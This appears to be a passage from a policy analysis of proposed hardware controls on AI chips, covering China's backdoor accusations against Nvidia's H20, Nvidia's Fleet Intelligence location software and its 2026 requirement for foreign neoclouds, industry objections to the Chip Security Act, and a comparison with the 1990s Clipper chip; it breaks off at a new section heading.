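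Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging the use of H20s to a range of companies, but the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A hidden shut-off would do the most damage there. Protectionism alone doesn't easily explain this focus, because a government that only wanted to win customers for Huawei would have had more reason to concentrate on the big commercial buyers.

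Washington's behaviour is the best argument for taking the concern seriously. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and promised in July to let sales resume. Because the restriction did not rely on any special feature in the chip, it affected only new deliveries. If every installed H20 had needed a new licence each month, as an offline licensing scheme might require, the same decision could have stopped chips that Chinese companies had already paid for, well before July. Beijing had reason to dislike depending on a supplier whose government was considering such a mechanism, even if it did not believe the H20 contained one.

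Tracking by itself was a much smaller threat to lawful H20 customers, because a location check on a chip licensed for China would only confirm that the chip was in China. Smugglers and their customers had the most to lose from the Chip Security Act, although a lawful buyer might still have objected to telling an American company where its data centres were.

The H20 was also hard to clear of suspicion. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told reporters that most of the chip's design was secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed-source, so nobody could quickly verify Nvidia's denial. This is true, and a reasonable ground for keeping the chip out of a military laboratory. But it applies to nearly every advanced foreign chip, so it is no particular reason to think the H20 had a backdoor. 马 and 武 went further, suggesting that American agencies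 might install one without the manufacturer's knowledge. In that case, even an honest and complete answer from Nvidia could not have satisfied the CAC.

Chinese officials seem to have had mixed motives. Their fear of American control was probably genuine, since the proposals existed and would worry a senior official in any country. The accusation against the H20 itself looks more opportunistic. It was the least supported of the CAC's claims, and the CAC made it just when Beijing had the most to gain from making the chip less attractive.

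### What happened to purchases

Nvidia expected strong demand when the ban ended. In the week of the summons, DW cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 sets of H20 chips from TSMC. Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying them. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, then said that it had enough processors and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language reporting. Tencent said it would rely on more efficient software and domestic chips. It may have decided this for commercial reasons, but it would have had little to gain by contradicting the government's advice.

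The Trump administration later allowed sales of the H200, a much more capable chip that Nvidia had not designed for China. Official Chinese purchases remained uncertain, but unofficial demand stayed high. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia chips, including the H100 and H200. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes planned investments as well as finished installations, so it overstates how many chips are in use.

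The risk of a remote shutdown evidently did not deter these buyers, even though they faced a greater risk than H20 customers would have, because an American shut-off would first target chips that had reached China without permission. Their choices are weaker evidence of what the central government believed, since a provincial data centre that needs computing power may ignore a warning from Beijing or never receive it.

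Reuters also reported that month that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong waiting to go to the mainland, and that Chinese authorities were approving them. When asked about this on 9 November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China's position on American chips was consistent, and referred the reporter to the responsible departments, according to 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*. If Beijing lets in that many, it will be hard to argue that it considers Nvidia's chips too dangerous to use. It might still keep them out of sensitive work, as it advised doing with the H20.

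### Beijing's position in 2026

By 2026 Chinese officials were objecting to American chip legislation mainly on economic grounds. In July, after reports that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu also told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In the remarks that Chow quotes, Liu does not mention backdoors or remote shutdown, although the Chip Security Act had prompted the CAC's complaint a year earlier.

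The foreign ministry repeated this position on 13 November, when a Bloomberg reporter asked whether efforts in Congress and the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power abroad would violate the two countries' trade truce. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, replied that China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both sides should carry out what their leaders had agreed, as 孟 (2026) reported in *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*.

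The emphasis may have changed for a few reasons. Two of the three bills in the defence package did not concern features inside chips, so a joint response would naturally focus on trade. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet in Shenzhen, and a new accusation of sabotage might have harmed the talks. It is also awkward for a government to protest that Washington is withholding chips while warning its own companies that the chips are unsafe.

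On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its location-checking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which gave Beijing something new to object to. The ministry's remarks earlier that month predated the announcement. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese technology press article carried by the news portal ifeng, covered it the next day. The full headline said that 100,000 chips were already under "monitoring", but the article itself cautioned readers not to think of the software as a GPS locator built into the chip or as a remote shutdown system, a distinction the CAC had not made in July 2025.

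## What did chipmakers oppose, and what did they build themselves?

Nvidia objected to hardware that would let an outsider switch off a customer's chip. The trade associations objected mainly to Congress requiring unproven security features, including location checks. Nvidia built its own location-checking software, which it says cannot disable a chip. It offered the software as an optional service in December 2025, and less than a year later announced that some foreign customers would have to use it. Nvidia can still say that its chips contain no kill switch, but it had defended software tools partly by arguing that customers could choose whether to use them.

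### Which proposals fit Nvidia's description?

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, a few days after the Chinese summons. He wrote that "some pundits and policymakers" wanted to require kill switches in the hardware, or "built-in controls" that could remotely turn off GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of processor that Nvidia sells as AI chips. Reber did not name a bill, a paper or a politician.

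Few published proposals fit the whole description. The CNAS and RAND licences could stop a chip, but the operator would know about them because the chip would periodically need a new one. Foster's boot lock would have been set out in public law. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, as introduced, would not have disabled anything, although the bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips might have led to something that did.

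Some proposals come closer to the "kill switch" label because they could bind chip owners without their consent. Customers might well have refused the compulsory firmware updates that Petrie suggested, if they had the choice. The remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues described would also apply to second-hand buyers, who might not know about it if the seller didn't tell them.

Read strictly, Reber's description fits what Beijing suspected much better than what researchers in Washington had written. It best matches the hidden power-cutting circuit that Chinese security researchers described that month, which the owner would neither know about nor accept. None of the American proposals had called for such a circuit.

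Reber's sentence can also be read more broadly, with the words about knowledge and consent applying only to "built-in controls" and every hardware kill switch being objectionable, disclosed or not. The rest of the post supports this reading. Reber compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and a driver who had read about the remote control in the sales contract would still have reason to dislike it. An expiring licence is more like a car that will not start unless the dealer renews the key each month, which is not much more attractive. On this reading, Reber's objection applies to real proposals in the 2024 papers, and disclosing the mechanism would not answer it.

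But he overstated how many products were at stake. The post opens with a list of machines that use Nvidia's chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. The 2024 proposals would mostly not have covered consumer hardware. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act also excluded it, along with "edge devices", which do their computing outside a data centre. A hospital that rented data-centre chips might suffer if a licence failed to arrive, but its scanners would probably keep working.

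### A message to Washington and Beijing

Reber was writing for both the American and Chinese governments. He told American readers that kill switches would harm the country's economic and security interests, and that hardware integrity should be a nonpartisan matter. Chinese officials would have been more interested in his remark that some people suspected kill switches "might already exist". He told both that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", answering the Chinese regulator's question about whether the chips had them and arguing that Congress should not require them.

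The post offers little evidence for the factual claim. Reber recommended internal testing and independent validation as general practice but cited no audit of the H20, so a Chinese buyer had only the company's word. His assurance that trustworthy systems "never will be" built with such features was weaker still, because Nvidia has to obey American law. If Congress required a shut-off in exported chips, Nvidia could comply or stop exporting. Its promise to Chinese customers about future chips therefore depended on whether its lobbying in Washington succeeded.

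American supporters of the Chip Security Act took the post as an attack on their bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted the three demands in the post's title and answered, "Neither do we." Both sides opposed secret kill switches, but they disagreed about whether the law should make chipmakers check where their chips are, a question Reber's post does not discuss.

### Optional software and fixed hardware

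Reber argued that phone features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe, which some people had cited, are optional software under the user's control, not hardware backdoors. He wrote that hardwiring a kill switch would create "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Nvidia preferred open software that would handle diagnostics, performance monitoring and security patches with the customer's knowledge and consent.

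This contrast combines several differences that need not go together. A phone's remote wipe is optional, it is software, and the owner holds the password. Only the owner's hold on the password keeps it from being a kill switch. If the phone's maker could wipe it without asking, the software would be as dangerous to the owner as a hardware switch. A hardware lock to which only the owner had the key would give nobody else control.

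Reber has a point about hardware, because a company can usually patch faulty software but may have to replace a chip with a faulty circuit. However, how easily a company can fix a mistake does not determine who should be able to stop the chip. Petrie's licensing scheme used only firmware, which a manufacturer can update, but a regulator could still have used it to stop a customer's machines.

The contrast between hardwired kill switches and optional tools also leaves out compulsory software, the most likely result of the Chip Security Act. A chipmaker could have met the bill's original requirement with a software update that let chips answer pings. Reber gave no opinion on such an update.

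### The trade associations' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act by name in a statement of 3 March 2026 (SIA, 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to legislate complex and costly security features could undermine global trust in American semiconductors.

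Reber thought hardware kill switches were a bad idea however well they were built, whereas Neuffer's objection would be much weaker if wide testing showed that the mechanisms worked. Neuffer's objection is also broader, because "on-chip mechanisms" could mean anything from a location check to a shut-off.

Neuffer was partly right about testing. Developers had demonstrated location checks on H100s, but a demonstration by cooperative engineers doesn't show that the checks would hold up over years of use by customers who may want to cheat. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of basic location checks, since the Action Fund quotes Nvidia itself as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The reference to "on-chip" mandates also fits the bill as introduced better than the version the House committee approved later that month, which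 audits alone might have satisfied.

Technology and semiconductor associations had made a similar case in an earlier letter, which the Action Fund answered. The associations wanted location checks to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required them. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22, since the same groups that opposed deployment were citing the lack of it as evidence. That criticism is fair, but chipmakers could try the technology with willing customers, as Nvidia soon did.

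The associations also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, so pings could not reach the chips inside. The Action Fund replied that the bill let such sites use on-site audits or certifications by an American company instead. This is true of drafts since July 2025, but these alternatives give up the main advantage of pings, which is checking a chip without visiting it. A smuggler might also run an air-gapped data centre to avoid pings.

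Another objection was that tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive", in the words of the Information Technology Industry Council, quoted by the Action Fund. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* explains how a mandate might hurt sales. It accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that American control over the technology is deepening. This is close to Castro's argument about foreign buyers, and the Chinese summons gives it some support. The argument also implies that buyers would react differently to the same software if the chipmaker had asked for it instead of the government.

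Some companies disagreed with the associations. In June 2026, six companies backed the Act in a letter to congressional leaders, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected better verification to reassure customers and bring "faster export approvals" and access to new markets. The associations and these companies could each be right about different buyers. A data-centre company in Malaysia that cannot get chips because officials fear smuggling might gain from tracking, while buyers who already get chips freely might only resent it.

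SIA's members have included AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, so its statement gives some idea of the industry's common position. It does not show what the companies thought privately or what their engineers believed they could do.

### Foster's account of Nvidia's private view

Foster says Nvidia's representatives were much more confident in private ("yeah, of course we can do this") than SIA was in public. He admitted that the representatives "never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America notes that Foster had not asked why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

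Foster is the only witness and a sponsor of the bill, so his account warrants some caution. It is also unclear what "this" refers to. Nvidia's representatives may have meant a basic check on honest customers, which would be far easier than one that a determined smuggler could not fool. If so, SIA could have doubted that the harder version was possible without contradicting Nvidia.

Foster's account is very plausible for the basic version. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its new software could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could help prevent smuggling. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use that software to verify locations. MIT Technology Review thought the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had made public, but the statement the Action Fund attributes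 to Nvidia goes nearly as far.

That autumn, Nvidia argued publicly that tracking was hardly needed. When the magazine asked in October whether the software could be used against smuggling, Nvidia declined to answer directly, saying instead that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, which it called "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had. That is a reason not to bother with location checks, but it doesn't address whether they would work.

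### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia seems to have offered an early version of the software as GPU Health, which it described in almost the same words as the later product. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data-centre operators save energy and find failing parts. Nvidia did not mention smuggling or export controls in the announcement, but it repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". TechSpot noticed that the dashboard could show where the GPUs were.

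Nvidia released the service generally in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. It works as follows:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains the chips.
2. The agent reads data from the server, the chips and the connections between them, including temperature, power use, how busy the chips are and any errors.
3. It sends these data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service looks for faults and shows the operator a dashboard of its chips, either worldwide or by site.
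4. On newer chips the agent also collects a signed measurement of the chip's firmware, every day or on request. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurement with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator can download reports that list its chips and say whether they passed.

Nvidia has published less about how the service determines location. According to its technical post, operators can group servers into "compute zones" based on where they enrolled them, so a zone might be little more than a label the operator chose. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that the software uses network data and system settings instead of GPS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that it also uses communications latency, the time a signal takes to travel.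 If so, part of the method resembles ping-based verification and has similar limits, such as difficulty locating a chip that responds slowly.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations of chip. The service can monitor the H100, H200 and H20, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but it can't attest them. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and Nvidia has made its code public, so a dishonest operator could presumably send fake readings for an H100 it had already sold. Faking a Blackwell chip's readings would require forging a signature, which is much harder unless the operator can extract the key. Nvidia might extend attestation to H100s, since they already contain keys for it.

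Publishing the code lets honest customers see what the agent collects, but it also lets smugglers learn what a convincing report looks like.

### Can Fleet Intelligence disable a chip?

Nvidia wrote in December 2025 that its Fleet Intelligence software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", and in May that the agent was read-only. By that description, a chip that fails attestation or stops reporting keeps running, and people have to decide what to do about it. When no signal comes, Fleet Intelligence is therefore like a ping timed by a server and unlike an offline licence.

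Customers can check some of this themselves by inspecting the agent's code. But the agent is separate from the drivers and firmware that run the chip, so a read-only agent does not rule out a shut-off in those, which is what Zhou Hongyi and other Chinese critics worried about. The agent's harmlessness is therefore not evidence for Nvidia's broader denial, though a possible shut-off elsewhere does not make the agent itself a kill switch.

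Privacy is a more reasonable concern. Unlike a ping, Fleet Intelligence can send Nvidia data on how much power a chip draws and how hard it is working. The Action Fund notes that power patterns might reveal when a company is training an AI model, and argues that such data is far more invasive than anything the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia said in December that customers could manage and customise what they sent. Nvidia discloses the collection, so the software isn't spyware, but a cloud provider that only wanted to prove where its chips were might prefer to send less.

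### The requirement for neoclouds

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia had earlier presented the software as a dashboard for saving energy, but now described it as a secure tool that customers could use to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the export-control agency. Customers in the United States, and foreign companies that are not neoclouds, can apparently still choose whether to use it.

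The information goes first to the operator and to Nvidia's cloud service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, writes that the records are used in the BIS audits. Nvidia did not describe a live feed to the government, and its wording suggests that customers would produce the records when auditors asked. American officials may still be able to see a foreign customer's records.

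Nvidia's paragraph on the requirement includes neither a start date nor a penalty for refusing. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to the customer, as Nvidia did in June 2025 with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company now under investigation for smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators the decision followed visits to Megaspeed's data centres, where the company seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". Ending sales affects future orders but does not turn off the chips a customer already has.

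The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the requirement. That is a serious test, which partly addresses the associations' complaint about deployment. But smugglers took even more chips to China in 2024 alone, 140,000 by an estimate the Action Fund cites. The chips that operators enrolled voluntarily are also probably the least likely to go missing.

Political pressure evidently influenced the timing. The announcement came a week after Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang as chief executive and a day before House lawmakers questioned him. BIS had also just begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that the licensing rules were another hurdle for honest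 customers, but that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get them approved. This is roughly the bargain that the six companies had described to Congress, though customers who cannot get the chips without approval are not entirely free to refuse it.

### Huang's testimony

On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, who built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. The emphasis had changed a good deal since October, when the company claimed that diversion was insignificant, though the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

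He also told the senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". "Deployed" is fair. The software could plausibly help detect smuggling when a chip stops reporting or reports from the wrong place, although a chip that stops reporting may just be broken. "Prevent" is a stronger claim, because the software cannot stop anybody from moving a chip or switching it on in China. It could deter a cloud company that wants to buy from Nvidia again, but probably not a shell company that plans to disappear after one large order.

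Location checks also miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Senator Tim Scott complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fleet Intelligence would correctly show those chips in their approved data centres. Nvidia has promised to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide, but that is a separate measure. Huang acknowledged the difficulty when another senator asked about such rentals, saying the final users were "not my customers".

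He also said that some customers or countries might not accept the technology. This seems inconsistent with a requirement that Nvidia had announced three days earlier. He may have meant customers the requirement does not cover, or neoclouds that would rather give up Nvidia's chips than comply. If Nvidia instead made exceptions wherever a government objected, the checks would be missing in the countries least willing to help with enforcement.

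### Does compulsory use fit the 2025 defence?

Reber had defended software that was optional, under the user's control, and used with knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence met that description in December 2025, but it now meets only part of it for foreign neoclouds.

| Reber's standard | As announced in December 2025 | Under the requirement for non-US neoclouds |
|---|---|---|
| Software instead of fixed hardware | Yes | Yes, although attestation relies on keys in the chip |
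| Optional | Yes | No |
| Under the user's control | Yes; the customer installs it and may remove it | Partly; removing it would break Nvidia's requirement |
| With the user's knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| With the user's consent | Yes | Only as a condition of dealing with Nvidia |
| No power to disable the chip | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia has not broken the promise in the post's title, because software that openly reports a chip's location and condition is not a kill switch, a backdoor or spyware, even when it is compulsory. Reber never wrote that required location checks would be wrong, but his contrast between optional tools and hardware traps no longer describes what the company does. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. That description seems right.

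Nvidia could reply that a seller's terms differ from a government's orders, since a neocloud that dislikes them can buy from AMD or another supplier. DQIndia draws this distinction, but it is less persuasive because Nvidia's chips are hard to replace and the company says the records are for audits by an American export agency. A buyer who fears Washington's influence may not care much whether Congress or Nvidia wrote the rule.

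The requirement does not undercut all of the industry's arguments against the Chip Security Act. Nvidia can change or drop its own software far more easily than Congress can amend a law, and one chipmaker's experience does not show that every company could do the same. Nvidia can also keep opposing mandatory shut-offs, since it has not built any. But it would have more trouble arguing that mandatory location checks are infeasible, or that customers should always be free to refuse them.

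## Do the security and civil-liberties objections apply to the designs?

Critics of AI chip mechanisms, including Nvidia, have often compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and later abandoned. The comparison is fairly apt for a chip that an outsider can shut off by command, because anyone who stole the outsider's key could shut it off too. It is a poor fit for location checks timed by a server, which neither read a chip's data nor stop it from running. Most of the other security objections also apply more strongly to licences and shut-offs than to location checks. But the worry that officials will later find new uses for a mechanism applies to nearly all the designs.

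### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it instead. The new Clipper chip had a strong cipher, but the government would hold a key to every chip. Officials called this arrangement key escrow. It worked as follows:

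1. Two phones agreed on a temporary key for encrypting their call.
2. The chip locked a copy of the temporary key with a second key, unique to that chip. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, encrypted the whole package, and sent it along with the call.
3. The receiving chip checked the package and refused to decrypt the call unless the package looked valid.
4. Agents conducting a wiretap intercepted the call and the package, opened the package with a key common to all the chips, and read the serial number.
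5. They gave the number to two escrow agencies, each of which held a share of that chip's unique key. The agents combined the shares, unlocked the temporary key, and decrypted the call.

Export policy gave companies a reason to cooperate. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a special licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The government offered to let companies export products with key escrow freely. Officials described Clipper as voluntary, but a company that declined it had a harder time selling abroad. In 2024, RAND proposed exempting AI chips from export controls if they carried certain restrictions, a similar bargain that would be voluntary in the same limited sense. Critics who cite Clipper seldom mention this resemblance, though it is one of the closest between Clipper and the chip proposals.

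### What went wrong with it

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the best-known flaw in 1994 while experimenting with a related device that the NSA had given him. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed the chip made-up packages until one passed, which took about that many tries on average. The other phone would accept the call, but agents who opened the package would find nothing they could use.

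The flaw let users shut out authorised access, but it did not let anybody eavesdrop. NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that users' privacy was unaffected, and quoted Blaze's remark that a delay of 28 minutes was too long for setting up a phone call. It added that government researchers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. The episode is therefore a better warning about smugglers evading a chip mechanism than about hackers breaking in through one.

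Blaze's attack would not work against a well-designed chip licence, because a modern digital signature is too long to guess. But it shows that a small weakness in enforcement can defeat a mechanism even when its cipher is sound.

Course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) says the administration was already backing away from Clipper by July 1994. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his paper. A growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, and nobody wanted to pay for special hardware when software could encrypt messages almost for free. AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000, and no other company made a full product based on the system. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other explanations from the historical literature, including court challenges, disagreement with Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales, but notes that historians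 have done little to establish how much each mattered.

The government tried several revised schemes before it relaxed the export rules at the end of the decade. Police seem to have managed without key escrow. Blaze cites a federal report that counted 3,194 wiretaps in a year. Six encountered encryption, and none failed to produce evidence because of it. Investigators had learned to get messages from the computers at either end.

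The economic reason for Clipper's failure applies only weakly to AI chips. Companies that disliked Clipper could use free encryption software instead, but those that dislike a licensed AI chip may have no comparable chip to buy. Export officials also have fewer alternatives than the police did, because they cannot easily inspect a data centre in China.

### Clipper and the AI chip proposals compared

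| | Clipper | Location verification, timed by the server | Offline licensing | Remote disablement by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it open the user's data to outsiders? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can it stop the device? | Only from decrypting a call that lacks a valid package | No | Yes, when a licence lapses | Yes |
| What must the authority protect? | Shares of each chip's secret key | Records of where chips are | The key that signs licences, and the means of delivering them | The key that signs orders |
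| What could a thief do? | Decrypt calls | Learn roughly where chips are | Issue licences for smuggled chips | Shut down other people's chips |
| What if the authority goes offline? | Calls continue; agents cannot get keys | Chips run on without verification | Chips stop as their licences run out | Chips run on |

The analogy holds best for the central authority. Whoever signs shut-off orders has a key that hostile governments would want to steal, as they would have wanted to steal the escrow agencies' database. A licence-signing key is also valuable, but a thief would mainly use it to keep smuggled chips running, which would ruin the licensing scheme without stopping any honest owner's chip. To stop an honest owner's chip, an attacker would have to block the delivery of new licences or tamper with the chip.

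Server-timed location checks need no comparable secret. The verifier holds only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate a chip. However, a chipmaker that kept copies of the chips' private keys would create the target that Clipper's critics feared. The location records could also be sensitive.

The analogy's main weakness is that none of these mechanisms gives the authority access to content. This makes a large difference to the owner, because a company can restart a wrongly stopped chip after losing some work, but nobody can make a private conversation secret again once a stranger has heard it.

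Some other HEMs are more like Clipper. O'Gara and colleagues describe "detailed workload verification", which could check whether a developer had trained a model on data relevant to building weapons. They want chips to prove such facts without revealing the data, but a badly designed version could expose the kind of private information that Clipper's critics wanted to protect.

### Were security researchers opposed?

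Not everyone in the security field opposed these ideas. O'Gara and colleagues based their 2025 paper on an August 2024 workshop. The paper's ten authors include hardware-security academics from six universities and governance researchers from organisations such as RAND and the Center for AI Safety. They concluded that hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) could support export controls and safety rules, but that much of the engineering still needed research.

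Chip security has traditionally protected users from outside attackers. With a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), they acknowledge, "the users themselves could be attackers", a prospect that makes many security specialists uneasy. Engineers would have to defend the chip against its owner, who has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary to open it.

Rohlf (2024) was more sceptical, but mostly about whether the mechanisms would work. His April essay is closer to a demanding engineering review than to a campaign against kill switches. It compares the mechanisms to digital rights management (DRM), but also recommends the CNAS and RAND papers to readers.

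### A single point of failure

Rohlf was mainly concerned that if all the chips ran the same faulty software, an attacker who worked out how to unlock one could unlock the rest with almost no extra effort. He wanted a design in which unlocking chips takes effort at least in proportion to their number, for example because each chip holds a different key that someone must extract with laboratory equipment.

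Unlocking chips could cost far less if they share a flaw than if each needs separate laboratory work. In a hypothetical case where a shared flaw costs $5 million to find and $10 per chip to use, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $6 million, or $60 each. At $2,000 of laboratory work per chip, it would cost $200 million. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so the first attack would add almost nothing to a smuggler's costs, while the second would add 5%, which might still not deter a government.

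Ansari raises a related problem with designs that put all enforcement in one sealed processor beside the AI chip. A single processor is easier to protect physically, but it is also a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* offers probably the best reply, which is to spread thousands of security blocks across the chip so that an attacker would have to get around every one without damaging the chip. At Ansari's figure of fewer than 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or under 0.5%.

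This is a good defense against someone attacking one component with a probe. It only partly answers Rohlf, because thousands of copies of one circuit would share any mistake in its design. Ansari also notes that the blocks would be spread across the chip without a sealed enclosure to protect them.

Ansari's other reply is that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That seems right for a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying chips. Evidence of tampering is much less helpful against a buyer who has already smuggled the chips into China and does not care whether the US government finds out. O'Gara and colleagues, following CNAS, also distinguish between attackers who fear discovery and those who are indifferent to it.

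For honest owners, the weak point is more likely to be the licence issuer. Suppose every licence lasts 30 days and all owners renew ten days early. If the issuer's servers failed for a week, no chips would stop, but a six-week failure would stop them all. Letting any of several issuers renew a licence would allow the others to cover for one that failed, but a thief could then unlock smuggled chips with any one issuer's key. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by multiple parties as a subject for further research, and this trade-off is one reason to study it.

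### New routes for attackers

Luke O'Grady made the fullest version of this objection in a Center for Cybersecurity Policy piece on the Chip Security Act as introduced. O'Grady wrote that attackers who found a flaw in a chip's location feature might learn where the military and other sensitive users keep their chips or, worse, use the feature to break in and disable the chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly warned of "a global digital footprint" that would broadcast the locations of sensitive sites.

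The worry about location records is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what the records contain. A ping gives a rough distance from a server, often hundreds of kilometres, which would not help anyone find a particular building. A government register of each chip's location and user would be far more revealing, and the early House bill would have allowed the Commerce Department to keep one. Whoever held the register would have to guard it well, whether the entries came from pings or inspections.

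Hoefer was also considering beacons and GPS components, which ping-based designs do not need. He says that owners could route pings through proxy networks or disable them relatively easily. They could, but a delayed or missing reply would not serve as false proof of a chip's location. A regulator would still have to work out which of the chips that failed to reply were broken.

O'Grady's argument that attackers could disable chips is sound where a shut-off exists, and Sastry and colleagues had already given much the same warning. But O'Grady overstates the scale by writing that attackers could render "all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". The mechanisms were for advanced AI chips, which are a tiny fraction of the chips that American companies make. The argument also does not apply to a ping that the chip only signs and returns, unless a mistake in the ping software gives an attacker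 access to something else.

Rohlf notes that the protected environments where chips run their most sensitive code, including attestation code, have a long history of security flaws. CNAS, which wanted existing features hardened first, warned in December 2024 that rushed versions could force a trade-off between security and usability.

CNAS's better argument was that the hardening would be worth doing anyway. AI companies want secure chips to keep thieves from copying their models, and much of the same research would make HEMs more reliable. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of encrypting the traffic between chips, which would help a regulator limit the size of a cluster and also stop a spy from copying a model as it passed along the cables. A HEM can therefore close some routes for attackers while it opens others. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a finished design to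 test.

One defence against tampering could harm honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip might respond to tampering by deactivating itself or deleting data. If a sensor mistook a careless repair for an attack, the owner could lose a working chip without any regulator or criminal being involved. Critics who focus on hackers tend to overlook this risk. A location check without such a defence would avoid the risk but would be easier to fool.

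The newest entry in this debate is the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), by Mark Dalton. Its subtitle describes the Chip Security Act as "Building an Attack Surface". Dalton also complains that advancing the Act through the annual defence bill inhibits debate. This is a fair point, because the Act is a technical measure and its effects depend heavily on details that the Commerce Department would settle later.

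### Expanding the controls later

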